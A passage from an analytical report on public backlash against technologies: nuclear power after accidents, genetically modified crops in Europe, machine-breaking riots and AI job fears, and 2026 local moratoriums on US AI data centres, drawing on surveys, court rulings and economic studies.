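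The loss of the Integral Fast Reactor is more troubling because the project might have made reactors safer. Its designers at Argonne National Laboratory wanted a reactor that could recycle its own fuel and cool itself in an emergency. In April 1986, about three weeks before Chernobyl, they disabled a test reactor's normal emergency shutdown and cut off its coolant flow at full power. The reactor shut itself down without damage. The Clinton administration later argued for ending the project because the country didn't need it and its fuel cycle could spread weapons material. A healthy market for reactors would have weakened the first argument, so the backlash probably helped end the project by helping to keep that market closed.

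Public research budgets fell too. By the late 1990s the US Department of Energy was spending almost nothing on new research into fission reactors, though spending later recovered. Japan's spending on nuclear research halved between 2010 and 2015, after the 2011 Fukushima accident. The decline in Japan is easier to link to an accident than the decline in the US, because Japan's nuclear industry had not already collapsed.

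Patents are weak evidence of a much larger loss. Poberejsky and Gex found that patents on "obtaining energy from radioactive sources" fell from about 250 a year before Three Mile Island to around 30 in 1980, and stayed below 50 for the next twenty years. They conclude that without this fall, reactors would be about three times as powerful today. But the category mainly covers devices such as nuclear batteries, and the separate categories for reactors and power plants show no such collapse. A change in how officials classified patents may also partly explain the fall, because inventions take years to reach a patent office and a decline in research would normally show up more gradually.

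Russia and China offer a better test of how much the backlash mattered, because protesters there have far less power to stop a reactor. Russia has run one large breeder since 1980 and a bigger one since 2016, and China has built fast reactors of its own. Yet both countries build mostly ordinary water-cooled reactors, which suggests that public opposition was not the main obstacle to breeders. The backlash probably delayed breeders in the West by some years and helped move the leading work elsewhere, but their high cost has held them back everywhere.

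### What continued, and the return of political support

World nuclear capacity kept growing after Chernobyl, though more slowly (GZERO Media, 2026). France had started a large programme in response to the oil crisis, and its state-owned electricity company went from 43 reactors in 1985 to 58 by the early 2000s. The Soviet Union largely stopped expanding nuclear power after the accident, once political reform had made protest possible, but Russia later resumed construction and became a leading nuclear exporter. China had no nuclear power plant in 1986 and now often builds a reactor in four to six years. Even Ukraine eventually got more than half its electricity from nuclear power. The Kennan Institute observes that countries closer to Chernobyl seem less affected by the memory of it.

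Support has also returned in the West, partly because nuclear power emits little carbon dioxide. In 2024 Congress passed a law to speed up the licensing of new reactors, and in May 2025 President Trump signed four executive orders to speed it up further. That month, Belgium's parliament repealed the country's plan to abandon nuclear power.

The American industry has lost much of its experience. The NRC authorised no new reactor between 1979 and 2012. The two it then approved at the Vogtle plant in Georgia were first estimated to cost $14 billion, but the estimate had reached $25 billion by 2020. At Vogtle and a similar project in South Carolina, workers placed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than industry guidelines assumed, possibly in part because of gaps in skills and training.

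Faster licensing could also provoke a new backlash if people stop trusting the regulator. In *When Power Becomes a Liability*, Lovering writes that Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner without cause a few weeks after the orders, and that an official rewriting nuclear rules reportedly told colleagues to assume the agency would do as it was told. An accident at a reactor approved this way would give opponents a much stronger case than they had in 1979.

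## Genetically modified crops in Europe

Opposition to nuclear power grew after accidents, but Europeans strongly opposed genetically modified (GM) crops even though nobody had shown that they harmed the people who ate them. Scientists alter the genes of these crops in the laboratory, often by adding a gene from another species, so that the plants can, for instance, survive a weedkiller or make their own insecticide. The European Union (EU) approved no new GM products for more than five years from late 1998, and its farmers still grow very few GM crops. Companies also ran far fewer field trials there, so the backlash affected research as well as sales.

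### A backlash without an accident

In March 1996 the British government announced that BSE, a fatal brain disease of cattle, had probably spread to people, after years of assurances that beef was safe. Although BSE had nothing to do with genetic modification, the first large shipments of GM soya arrived from the United States that autumn, when many Europeans no longer trusted officials who told them a food was safe. Nanowerk News' *Europeans and biotechnologies in 2010* (2010) links the 1990s crisis of confidence in technology to BSE, contaminated blood and other perceived failures of regulation.

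Critics and parts of the press called the new products "Frankenfoods". According to Último Segundo's *O que são alimentos editados geneticamente?* (2026), some environmentalists said the foods could cause allergies or resistance to antibiotics. Other critics feared that GM seeds would give corporations more control over farmers, or that modified genes would spread to other crops. Food tests could address only the health objections.

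Eurobarometer, the European Commission's series of opinion surveys, includes an index of optimism about biotechnology, which is the number of optimists minus the number of pessimists, as a percentage of everyone who gave an opinion. In Britain the index fell from 47 in 1993 to 26 in 1996 and 5 in 1999, which is consistent with BSE as a cause. But in Germany it fell from 42 to 17 between 1991 and 1993, before the British announcement, so BSE can't be the whole explanation.

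By 2005, optimism about biotechnology had returned to its 1991 level across the EU. *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005* (Gaskell, Allansdottir and colleagues, 2006) found wide support for medical and industrial uses and concluded that resistance to GM food was an exception. Among people with clear views on GM food, 58% opposed it. An earlier analysis, *Agricultural Biotech And Public Attitudes In The EU* (Gaskell), found Europeans neutral about agricultural biotechnology in general but opposed to GM food, so they seem to have objected more to eating the crops than to growing them.

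The Eurobarometer surveys also asked whether governments and industry should encourage GM food. These are the percentages who agreed, among people with an opinion:

| Country | 1996 | 1999 | 2005 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 52 | 37 | 35 | 44 |
| France | 43 | 28 | 23 | 16 |
| Germany | 47 | 42 | 22 | 22 |
| Greece | 49 | 21 | 14 | 10 |
| Spain | 66 | 58 | 53 | 35 |

Downs expected public alarm to fade once people grew bored or discouraged. Media attention to GM food probably did decline after 1999, but acceptance was lower in all five countries in 2010 than in 1996, so people can still reject a technology when asked about it, even if they have stopped thinking about it.

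Gaskell and colleagues found that Canadians and Europeans held similar views on GM food, yet Canada became one of the main growers of GM crops. Opinion alone therefore doesn't explain what happened in Europe, where shops and governments acted differently from those in Canada.

### Supermarkets as a channel

In 1996 two British supermarket chains began to sell purée made from GM tomatoes. It was cheap and clearly labelled, and it sold well at first. GM soya caused more trouble because American exporters mixed it with ordinary soya, and manufacturers used soya in a large share of processed foods, so shoppers had no way to avoid it. The frozen food chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own-brand products in 1998. Most of its larger British competitors followed in 1999, and the tomato purée disappeared from the shelves too.

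Supermarkets had little to lose by removing GM ingredients, because the first GM crops mainly made farming easier and gave shoppers no benefit they would notice. Suppose 5% of a chain's customers would switch to a competitor to avoid GM ingredients and the other 95% don't care (invented figures). The chain then gains by removing the ingredients if replacements are cheap enough. Retailers can therefore respond to a backlash too weak to decide an election. They can also act within months and without proof of harm.

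Once supermarkets ask for non-GM soya, food manufacturers have to find it, and traders pay farmers to grow it, including farmers in other countries. A seed company may then have every approval it needs and still find no buyers. An AI developer that sells directly to the public has no retailer in between, but one that relies on a few large business customers might be in a similar position to the seed company.

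### A halt without a law

The EU stopped approving new GM products by informal agreement. *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants* (Lheureux and Menrad, 2004) reports that no new GM product received approval for sale after October 1998. In June 1999 the environment ministers of Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg agreed to suspend all applications until the EU had stricter rules on safety, labelling and traceability (records that follow a product through the supply chain). Germany and Belgium joined them in 2001.

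The first five countries had enough votes to prevent any application from getting the usual majority. The Commission could still have approved products without that majority, but it waited. Agence Europe's *Previous European moratorium on GMOs* notes that the countries which later complained blamed the Commission for doing nothing.

The first of the stricter rules, a 2001 law on the release of GM organisms, took effect in October 2002. Two further laws, passed in 2003 and applied from April 2004, required labels on food and animal feed from GM crops, except for accidental traces below 0.9%. The Commission ended the halt in May 2004 by approving a GM sweetcorn for import. Counting from the arrival of the soya in 1996, the policy lag was under three years for the informal halt and about seven and a half for the full set of rules. The starting point is debatable because the backlash had no focusing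 event of its own; the sudden harm was BSE, which came from a different technology.

The United States, Canada and Argentina took the EU to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2003. Together they grew 80% of the world's GM crops, according to *WTO panel rules EU moratorium on GMOs was illegal* (2006), an article from CORDIS, the EU's research news service. The Commission denied that there had ever been a halt in approvals. According to the WTO (2006) summary of the case, the panel of judges found a general halt from June 1999 to August 2003 and undue delays for 24 of the 27 products in dispute. It also found that national bans on products the EU had already approved lacked proper risk assessments.

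In its ruling, the panel objected to the delays but rejected several other complaints about the halt. It did not tell the EU to abandon its approval system, which was working again by then. Cultivation hardly changed after the ruling. National governments continued to disagree, and in 2015 the EU allowed each country to ban cultivation of an approved crop for reasons other than safety, such as farm policy or land use. More than half of the member states did so within the year.

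### Few GM crops in the fields, many in the feed

In 2002 EU farmers grew GM crops on about 25,000 hectares, mainly insect-resistant maize in Spain, out of 58.7 million hectares worldwide. By 2009 the EU had about 95,000 hectares out of 134 million. Its share was below 0.1% in both years. Some countries have since stopped growing GM crops. Czech farmers began planting GM maize in 2005 but no longer grow any, which iDNES.cz's *Jednodušší genetické úpravy rostlin dostaly v EU zelenou* attributes to the administrative burden.

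Europe continued to import GM crops on a much larger scale than it grew them. European farm animals eat a lot of GM soya, and their meat, milk and eggs need no GM label. The backlash therefore had the most effect where people could see the technology, in local fields and on food labels.

### The fall in field trials

A new GM crop takes 8–12 years of research and development. After the laboratory stage, researchers run field trials, growing the crop on small outdoor plots to check that the new gene is stable, compare the plant with ordinary varieties and look for risks. In the EU they must notify a national authority before a trial, and Lheureux and Menrad used these notifications to count the trials.

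European notifications of GM field trials fell by 76% between 1998 and 2001, to 61. *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research*, a *Nature Biotechnology* report copied by the anti-GM campaign group GMWatch, gives a peak of 254 in 1998 and an estimate of 33 for 2002. The United States had between 900 and 1,100 a year, but an American notification covers one year, while the average European one covers 2.6. Adjusted for this, the European figures correspond to about 660 American notifications in 1998 and 160 in 2001. Europe seems to have gone from roughly two thirds of the American level to about one sixth, although other differences between the two systems make this a rough comparison.

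The ministers had suspended only approvals for sale. Although field trials remained legal, companies ran fewer of them because a trial is an expensive step towards a product they no longer expected to sell. In a survey for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's scientific service, two thirds of large companies said they had cancelled at least one GM research project. The main reasons companies and institutes gave were the unclear legal situation, low public acceptance and an uncertain market. The survey is weaker evidence than the count of trials because companies routinely cancel projects, and those that wanted looser rules had a reason to blame the existing ones.

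Researchers expected a surge in trials once the EU had its labelling and traceability laws, according to CORDIS's *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials*. But Environment Daily's *New EU rules fail to halt fall in GM research* (2004) describes a Commission review that found a steep decline in most member states even after the 2001 law. The trials that did take place had revealed either nothing unusual or no sign of risk, but people feared activists would destroy the plants. Clearer rules remove one reason for caution, but they don't create demand for the product.

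The 76% figure probably overstates the loss of frontier research. Herbicide tolerance made up 42% of the traits in European trials between 1991 and 2001, and many of those trials must have tested a known type of plant to prepare it for sale. Cancelling such a trial delays a product more than a discovery. Lheureux and Menrad do report harm to earlier-stage research, citing an analysis that found falling scientific output in European plant biotechnology. They attribute the decline to uncertainty over whether anyone could sell the results, but they don't say how large it was. Counting European patents would not measure it reliably, because a company can patent in Europe a plant that it developed in America.

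Plants that produce medicines are a clearer example of research that stayed in the laboratory. They accounted for 11% of the EU's laboratory projects on GM plants but only 16 field trial notifications from 1991 to 2001. The US government issued 198 permits for such plants between 1991 and mid-2002, mostly for trials after 1998.

### What moved and what stopped

Some companies moved work out of Europe. The Swiss company Syngenta shifted biotechnology work from Britain to North Carolina in 2004. The German company BASF announced in January 2012 that it would move the headquarters of its plant science business there too and would stop developing GM crops meant only for Europe.

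BASF had good reason to give up on the European market. The EU took from 1996 to 2010 to approve cultivation of the company's Amflora potato, which contained a modified starch for industrial use. BASF withdrew the potato less than two years later.

It is harder to establish how many others moved. Times Higher Education's *Lack of information and public scepticism on agricultural biotechnology* summarises the JRC study as finding that small companies had stopped innovative research and large ones had relocated theirs. Lheureux and Menrad, who both worked on that study, write more cautiously in their own article that small companies had scaled down and large ones were relocating, and that a complete withdrawal could be expected if the slowdown lasted. They don't name any companies.

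Global research on the main GM crops doesn't seem to have slowed much. The number of trials rose in the United States and in many countries in Asia, Africa and South America, and China built the largest plant biotechnology capacity outside the United States. Companies could develop and sell soya, maize and cotton seeds that tolerate weedkillers or resist insects within the United States.

Crops grown on less land were more vulnerable because testing and approval cost much the same however widely a crop is planted. Suppose they cost €20 million and the company earns €10 a hectare each year (invented figures). The company would recover the cost in one year from a maize variety grown on 2 million hectares, but would need a century for a vegetable grown on 20,000. Unlike the United States, the EU also required a new authorisation for any plant that combined two approved traits, which added to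 the cost.

Large companies ran almost three quarters of their GM crop trials on maize, oilseed rape and sugar beet, while universities and public institutes tested a much wider range, including fruit, trees and flowers. Trials of tomatoes, tobacco, fodder beet and cotton had almost disappeared from the EU by 2001. University departments can't move abroad as easily as multinationals can, so some of this work probably ended instead of moving.

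Buyers' resistance also stopped products in North America. The American company Monsanto withdrew an insect-resistant potato in 2001 after fast-food chains and processors rejected it. In 2004 it shelved a herbicide-tolerant wheat because farmers in the United States and Canada feared losing customers in Europe and Japan. Moving elsewhere could not solve this problem, because the resistance came from the people who would have bought the harvest.

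Trials of GM plants with better nutritional or industrial qualities declined on both sides of the Atlantic. Lheureux and Menrad blame technical difficulties and high costs, so the backlash was at most part of the reason. But Gaskell and colleagues thought that Europeans would stay sceptical until GM crops offered consumers a benefit, and the plants in these trials were the most likely to offer one. By making them harder to sell, the backlash may have helped to delay that benefit and prolong Europeans' scepticism.

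### Gene editing and the law of 2026

Newer techniques such as CRISPR let scientists change a plant's own genes at a chosen point, often without adding foreign genes. In July 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that GM law covered plants made this way but exempted those made by older methods that use radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations. The European Commission proposed lighter rules in 2023, and Parliament approved them on 17 June 2026 by 431 votes to 201 (Food Ingredients First, *NGT update*, 2026). The law came into force a month later but will apply only from July 2028, ten years after the court's decision.

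The EU reform divides gene-edited plants into two categories. The first, NGT-1, covers plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once officials have verified this, the plants count as ordinary crops. All other gene-edited plants remain under the GM rules, with full risk assessment and labelling, and individual countries can ban growing them. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* adds that Parliament insisted on keeping plants that tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides out of the lighter category. Plants with these traits, the two most common in the first GM crops, therefore remain under the GM rules.

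The remaining opposition is largely about ownership. IFOAM Organics Europe, which represents organic farming, told Food Ingredients First that its greatest worry was patents, which could give a few companies control over seeds. Parliament rejected amendments to restrict these patents. Mondaq's *EU Regulation On Gene-edited Plants Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that developers who apply for NGT-1 status will have to declare, in a public database, any relevant patents that they know of.

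Food from NGT-1 plants won't carry a label, but bags of seed will, and the database will list every variety. Even if the new law permits these crops, a supermarket could therefore avoid them by asking its suppliers to use other seed, as British chains did with soya in the late 1990s.

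## Backlash over lost jobs, from machine-breaking to AI

Job displacement has caused some of the most violent backlashes against technology. Workers can't refuse a machine their employer has bought the way European shoppers could refuse GM food. In early nineteenth-century England, workers destroyed machines across whole counties, and the government responded with soldiers and death sentences. Anger over AI and jobs has so far mostly led to contracts, regulations and bills about how employers use AI, which leave developers free to train new models.

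### Soldiers to protect the machines

On 11 March 1811, armed workers broke into a stocking factory near Nottingham and smashed its knitting frames. The reference publisher EBSCO describes the frames as a new type that made wide fabric for cheap seamed stockings. The attackers claimed to follow a mythical leader called Ludd and became known as Luddites. They also sent petitions and held public protests, according to The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*. Their attacks spread to Yorkshire and Lancashire in 1812 and later to Leicestershire and Derbyshire.

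The damage is hard to measure. One rough estimate, from the popular history site Timewise Traveller, is that the Luddites destroyed more than a thousand knitting machines. The government's response is better documented. Historian Eric Hobsbawm's *The machine breakers* puts the force sent against the Luddites at 12,000 troops, more than Wellington took to fight Napoleon's armies in Spain and Portugal in 1808. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in March 1812, and the authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813.

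A new law came about a year after the attacks began, but it protected the machines from the workers. Only about 3% of the English population could vote, and mill owners had far more influence in Parliament than their workers did. The main wave of attacks ended by December 1812, partly because the economy had improved.

The Swing riots of 1830 were larger. Farm labourers in southern and eastern England earned up to half of their winter income from threshing, which meant beating harvested grain by hand to loosen it from the husks. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times. The machines became cheaper and more reliable after 1810, so farmers bought more of them. In August 1830, labourers in Kent began to destroy them, and farmers received threatening letters signed by an imaginary "Captain Swing".

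More than 3,000 riots followed in 45 counties over the next two years, most of them before April 1831. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. The army put down the unrest, and the courts passed 252 death sentences. The government carried out 19 of them and sent nearly 500 people to penal colonies in Australia.

The rioters got many farmers to agree to pay a minimum wage, though some later broke the agreement. The riots also helped bring about the Reform Act of 1832, which extended the vote, though not to farm labourers. Parliament didn't restrict threshing machines.

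### Did the machines cause the riots?

The harvest of 1830 was poor, revolutions had broken out in France and Belgium, and many labourers had lost the common land where they once kept animals. Any of these could have started a riot even without machines. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) compared 9,674 English and Welsh parishes to try to isolate the effect of the machines.

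No official list of threshing machines exists, so the economists searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned one, usually for the sale or lease of a farm, and added machines recorded in farming surveys. The probability of a riot was 26.1% in parishes with a known machine and 13.6% in parishes without one.

This comparison could understate the machines' effect on unrest if farmers who expected trouble decided not to buy one, or overstate it if some unknown feature of a parish encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore looked for something that affected how many machines farmers bought but had no other connection with unrest, and chose heavy clay soil. Wheat was the only grain that farmers could profitably thresh with the early machines, and they grew less of it on English clay. A parish that was entirely clay had about half as many machines as one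 with no clay.

Clay parishes also had fewer riots in 1830–32. They had been no calmer than other parishes before 1830, and they did not differ much from them in population density, occupations or spending on the poor. The analysis relies on the assumption that soil affected riots only through machines. In a test of that assumption in an earlier version of the study, the result lost statistical significance only if other effects of soil accounted for about three quarters of the difference in riots.

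The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. By this method, each additional recorded machine led to about 6.5 more riots, which seems far too many when the average parish had 0.3. The estimate is probably too high because the newspapers missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had one advertised. If each recorded machine stands for roughly nine real ones, each real machine led to less than one additional riot.

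Caprettini and Voth also found that machines had about three times as much effect on riots in parishes far from manufacturing towns as in parishes nearby. They treat this as suggestive, but it makes sense, since a labourer near a growing town could take a factory job instead of rioting. The number of jobs lost may therefore be a poor guide to unrest unless we also know what other work people can find.

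### Slower adoption and the effect on invention

Hobsbawm believed that the Swing rioters were the most effective machine breakers because threshing machines never came back on the same scale. *Rage Against the Machines* (Voth and Caprettini, 2017), the earlier version of the study, tested this with advertisements from 1832 to 1853 for threshing machines and mowing machines, a newer invention that also saved labour. Among parishes within 35 kilometres of an attack on a threshing machine, those at an average distance from an attack adopted 42% more of the two machines than those where an attack took place.

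The movement delayed deployment for a long time, even though the army crushed it within months. But nervous farmers who owned machines might also have stopped mentioning them in the newspaper, which would look like slower adoption in the data.

The study also found an effect on invention. In the ten years after the riots, a parish at the average distance from them, about 32 kilometres, had a third more patent-holding inventors than an affected parish. This is weak evidence that frontier research slowed. The comparison leaves out the areas around 15 manufacturing centres, whose inventors registered 71% of patents before the riots and 75% afterwards. It also counts inventors by where they lived, so an inventor who moved from a troubled village to Manchester would look like a loss even if he kept inventing. The main text of the 2020 article leaves out both results. The case for slower adoption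 is plausible, but there is very little evidence of less invention in England as a whole.

### Contracts that limit automation

Modern workers with a strong union can bargain over a machine instead of breaking it. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for nearly five months in 2023, partly over AI. Under the contract they won, studios can't treat AI-generated text as a writer's work or require writers to use AI, and they must tell writers if any material they give them was generated by AI. The contract did not settle whether companies may train AI models on members' scripts, and the union only reserved its right to object. This was the one issue in the dispute that directly concerned how developers make their models, and the studios could not have settled it for every AI developer.

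Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days in October 2024. Their six-year contract, ratified in early 2025, bans fully automated terminals and equipment at those ports and sets conditions on partly automated cranes to protect jobs. The contract does not apply in Rotterdam or Shanghai, so a manufacturer can keep improving its automated cranes and sell them there.

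Unions have also accepted machines in return for money. In 1960, dockworkers on the American West Coast let employers mechanise in exchange for payments that supported early retirement and guaranteed earnings. Such a deal can speed up deployment because the employer pays once and then has less reason to fear a strike.

### The measured effect of AI on jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread job displacement. But among workers aged 22–25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones, up from 15% a year earlier. There was no similar gap among experienced workers.

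*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers' summary of the update, gives the changes behind the 19% figure. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of this age group fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. If both groups start at 100, they end at 89 and 110, and 89 is about 19% less than 110. Roughly half of the gap therefore comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so the 19% doesn't mean that a fifth of young people in the more exposed ones lost their jobs. The gap could also widen without a rise in graduate unemployment, if young people who fail to get one kind of job find another.

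It is also unclear how much of the gap AI caused. Fortune (2026) reported that Google economists blamed interest rates for the original findings. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept growing long after rates had peaked, and that it remains when they exclude technology companies. The declines are also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them. But the researchers acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they adjust for education, that it is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys, and that some of it opened before AI was widely used.

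The policy institute SIEPR, also at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found weaker hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain from 2022. ChatGPT came out only in November of that year, so other causes could also be involved. The evidence is still at an early stage, as the title of Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* suggests.

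Employers seem to have adjusted mostly by hiring fewer young people, with little change in how many workers leave. This affects the politics because a graduate whose applications go unanswered usually can't tell whether AI had anything to do with it, and has no workplace to organise or strike in. A farm labourer in 1830, by contrast, could see the machine that had taken his winter's work, and his neighbours had lost the same work at the same time.

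Public concern about AI and jobs is much wider than AI's measured effect on them. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by NDTV (2026), 84% of American voters saw AI as a threat to workers. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about eight in ten adults in an AP-NORC survey said it was extremely or very important for the government to protect the workforce. One respondent, a truck driver in Minnesota, still had his job but could imagine self-driving trucks running day and night. Many people are worried about losses that haven't happened yet, and their worries could fade if the losses don't come or grow if they do.

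### Rules on AI as a manager

The best-known labour bill on AI from 2026 is California's No Robo Bosses Act, which the state legislature approved at the end of its session. According to the California Senate's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), it would be the first such law in the country if enacted. It would bar employers from relying only on an automated system to fire or discipline a worker, and require a person to check any such decision that the system helped to make. Workers would also have the right to know if AI was involved and could ask to see the data behind the decision, according to *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026).

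Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader version, which would also have covered hiring and promotion, in October 2025. HR Dive reported that he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" for businesses that used even harmless tools. Bloomberg Law's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025) adds that the bill would have stopped companies from using AI to infer workers' religion. Its author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, introduced the narrower bill in 2026.

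The bill would not restrict model development. A software company could still build and sell the system, and the employer would have to pay someone to review its recommendations. The bill would also do little to protect jobs. A manager who decided, without advice from software, to replace a whole department with AI would comply with it. The bill addresses a real complaint, unfair treatment by a machine, but the dominant fear in the polls is unemployment.

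California had already introduced other workplace rules in 2025, including regulations on AI and employment discrimination. MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 8 AI Bills and Vetoes 3 Others* describes SB 53, a state law that requires frontier developers, who build the largest models, to adopt safety policies and guard against dangerous capabilities. That law came from concern about catastrophic accidents and misuse and had little to do with lost jobs.

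### Why the anger rarely reaches research

Workers have the most power over their own employer. Screenwriters can withhold scripts from a studio, and dockworkers can leave ships unloaded, but neither group can withhold anything an AI developer needs to train its next model. Their contracts therefore cover how their employers use the technology.

Severance pay, a guaranteed wage or a new qualification would help displaced workers more than a halt to AI training, which wouldn't bring back jobs lost to existing models. These measures also cause less political conflict for the government than fighting a growing industry. Congress took this approach in 1962, when it funded retraining for workers displaced by automation. Hans-Joachim Voth, who co-wrote the study of the Swing riots, similarly argued in an interview with the American Economic Association that societies should adopt the technology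 and use the welfare system to make sure nobody loses too much.

Compensation could still affect research if the money came from a tax on compute, because training uses a great deal of it, but the tax would have to be high. As an invented example, suppose a developer has a fixed training budget and the compute in its largest training run normally grows fourfold each year. A 20% tax would reduce the compute it can buy by one sixth, setting it back about seven weeks. A 100% tax would set it back six months. Either delay would happen only once, and growth would then continue at the old rate unless the tax kept rising. A government that paid displaced workers from this tax would also lose revenue if AI development slowed, so it might become less willing to restrict that development.

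A loss of expected revenue could have a larger effect. Much of what employers would pay for AI depends on how much labour it saves. Requiring a person to review each dismissal hardly changes that amount, but extending a rule like the dockworkers' ban on full automation to offices, banks and call centres could greatly reduce it. Investors might then put less money into the next model. AI shares fell sharply after the midterm elections of November 2026, and Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, lost 9.3% in a day. But according to NDTV, investors were mainly worried about scrutiny of data centres, and one day's trading is weak evidence of what will happen to research budgets.

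Rules that strict would need a much wider coalition of voters than the one behind California's bill. The workers with a measurable loss so far are mostly in their early twenties and in certain occupations, so they are a small group of voters. If the gap spread to experienced workers, the politics could change quickly, because they are more likely to have mortgages, belong to unions and vote.

Fortune reported that most Democrats and Republicans agree that the government should protect workers, but they may disagree about how. About three quarters of Democrats think AI is developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans, and about half of all adults say it is highly important to promote innovation. A politician could satisfy most of them with a retraining programme. Workers who wanted to slow AI development itself would probably need allies who can block something developers need,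 such as residents who can persuade a county council to refuse a site for a data centre.

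## The revolt against AI data centres in the United States

Residents of an American town can often block a data centre, a power over AI developers that screenwriters and dockworkers lack. ABI Research's *2026 U.S. Midterm Elections to Slow New Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that more than 500 counties and municipalities restricted or banned data centres during the year. New York and Texas introduced statewide pauses, and on 3 November voters backed limits in more than 40 local ballots. These measures will probably delay some data centres planned for 2028 and later. They have had little effect on the compute that developers will use before then, because most of the data centres that will supply it already have permission.

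### Five polls on the speed of AI

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares the AP-NORC survey with four other national polls from the same year. The share of people who thought AI was moving too fast, or who wanted companies to slow down or stop, ranged from 55% to 77%.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
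| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | What companies should do about the speed of AI research and development | 55% slow down or stop |
| Fox News | 23–26 January | The use of AI in the United States | 59% too quickly |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | The development of AI technology in the United States | 64% too fast |
| The Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | Whether AI is advancing "too quickly or too slowly" | 71% too quickly |
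| Quinnipiac University | 24–27 September | What companies should do about powerful AI systems until someone can evaluate their safety | 77% slow down or stop |

The CBS and Quinnipiac questions were the closest to being about frontier research, and they produced the lowest and highest figures. In the CBS poll, 37% of respondents wanted companies to keep the current pace, but only 14% did in Quinnipiac's poll about a week later. Quinnipiac offered a slowdown "until their safety can be evaluated", which gave respondents a reason for it and an end point. News of AI accidents that month may also have contributed to the gap. The Economist's question didn't mention a middle option, and only 21% said the pace was about right, compared with 27% in the AP-NORC poll and 33% in the Fox poll.

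In the three polls that asked about AI's speed, 54–59% of Republicans said it was too fast, but only 41% in the CBS poll wanted companies to slow down or stop. The samples differ, but the gap suggests that a fair number of Republican voters dislike the pace of AI and still don't want anyone to restrict it.

### How worry about AI became a local vote

AI ranked very low among voters' national concerns in June, but it is a much more pressing issue for people who live near a proposed data centre. They know where the centre would be built and which councillors will vote on it, and they may have to share some of the costs.

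Electricity bills are probably the main reason opposition spread beyond the immediate neighbours. Utilities buy much of their power on a wholesale market, so a very large new customer can push up the price for everyone. Fortune (2026) cites studies projecting that data centres will raise wholesale electricity costs by 6–29% by the end of the decade. CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium* describes Cornell University research on four major grids, which found that the extra cost in 2025 fell hardest on lower-income rural households.

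Electricity bills had already changed an election in Georgia, where voters choose the commission that regulates utilities. Democrats won two of its five seats in 2025, after a campaign about the effect of data centres on prices. In November 2026 they won a third and took control of the commission for the first time since 1996, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). In Texas, the complaint was partly about the state's sales tax exemption for data centres, which is projected to cost about $3.3 billion. An organiser in El Paso told Ruddock that rural Texans resented the exemption while their schools were closing.

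Political opinion changed quickly in New Mexico, where developers are building a 1,400-acre campus called Project Jupiter for Oracle and OpenAI. In July, four Democratic legislators proposed a statewide moratorium, and colleagues told them it was "dead on arrival". By December the governor-elect supported one, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). So did Nathan Small, a legislator who had backed Project Jupiter early on and had since heard from constituents about electricity prices and water. Micaela Lara Cadena, one of the original four, suspects that these new supporters will weaken the rules that follow the moratorium.

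Future opposition depends partly on whether people object to AI or to the data centres. Junie Joseph, a state representative who is drafting a moratorium in Colorado, said, "The concern is not about the technology itself." But in the exit poll that CBS News describes, voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed a data centre in their community, while those who expected it to help society were more open to one. OpenAI promised on 5 November to pay the full cost of the electricity and infrastructure its data centres need. Such a promise could ease opposition if electricity bills are the main complaint, but it would do little to reassure people who think the models are dangerous.

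### Local bans, state pauses and a bill in Congress

Most local rules are moratoriums that last a few months to a year while officials rewrite zoning laws. ForkLog (2026) reported that a public tracker listed 58 moratoriums in force on 14 April. By late July, at least 100 localities had approved one, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026). The later figure of 500 also includes permanent bans and milder restrictions, so comparing it with these counts doesn't show exactly how fast the movement grew.

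State legislatures once competed to attract data centres. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) reviewed 473 bills from the 2026 sessions and found that about 11% offered or increased incentives, down from 32% in Bernard's review a year earlier. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium in April, but the governor vetoed it because it did not exempt one project with strong local support.

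New York became the first state with a moratorium. Its legislature passed a 12-month freeze on permits in early June, as Dalban (2026) reported in *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium*. In July the state used an executive order to pause state environmental permits for data centres that use at least 50 megawatts. The pause lasts up to a year while officials consider new rules.

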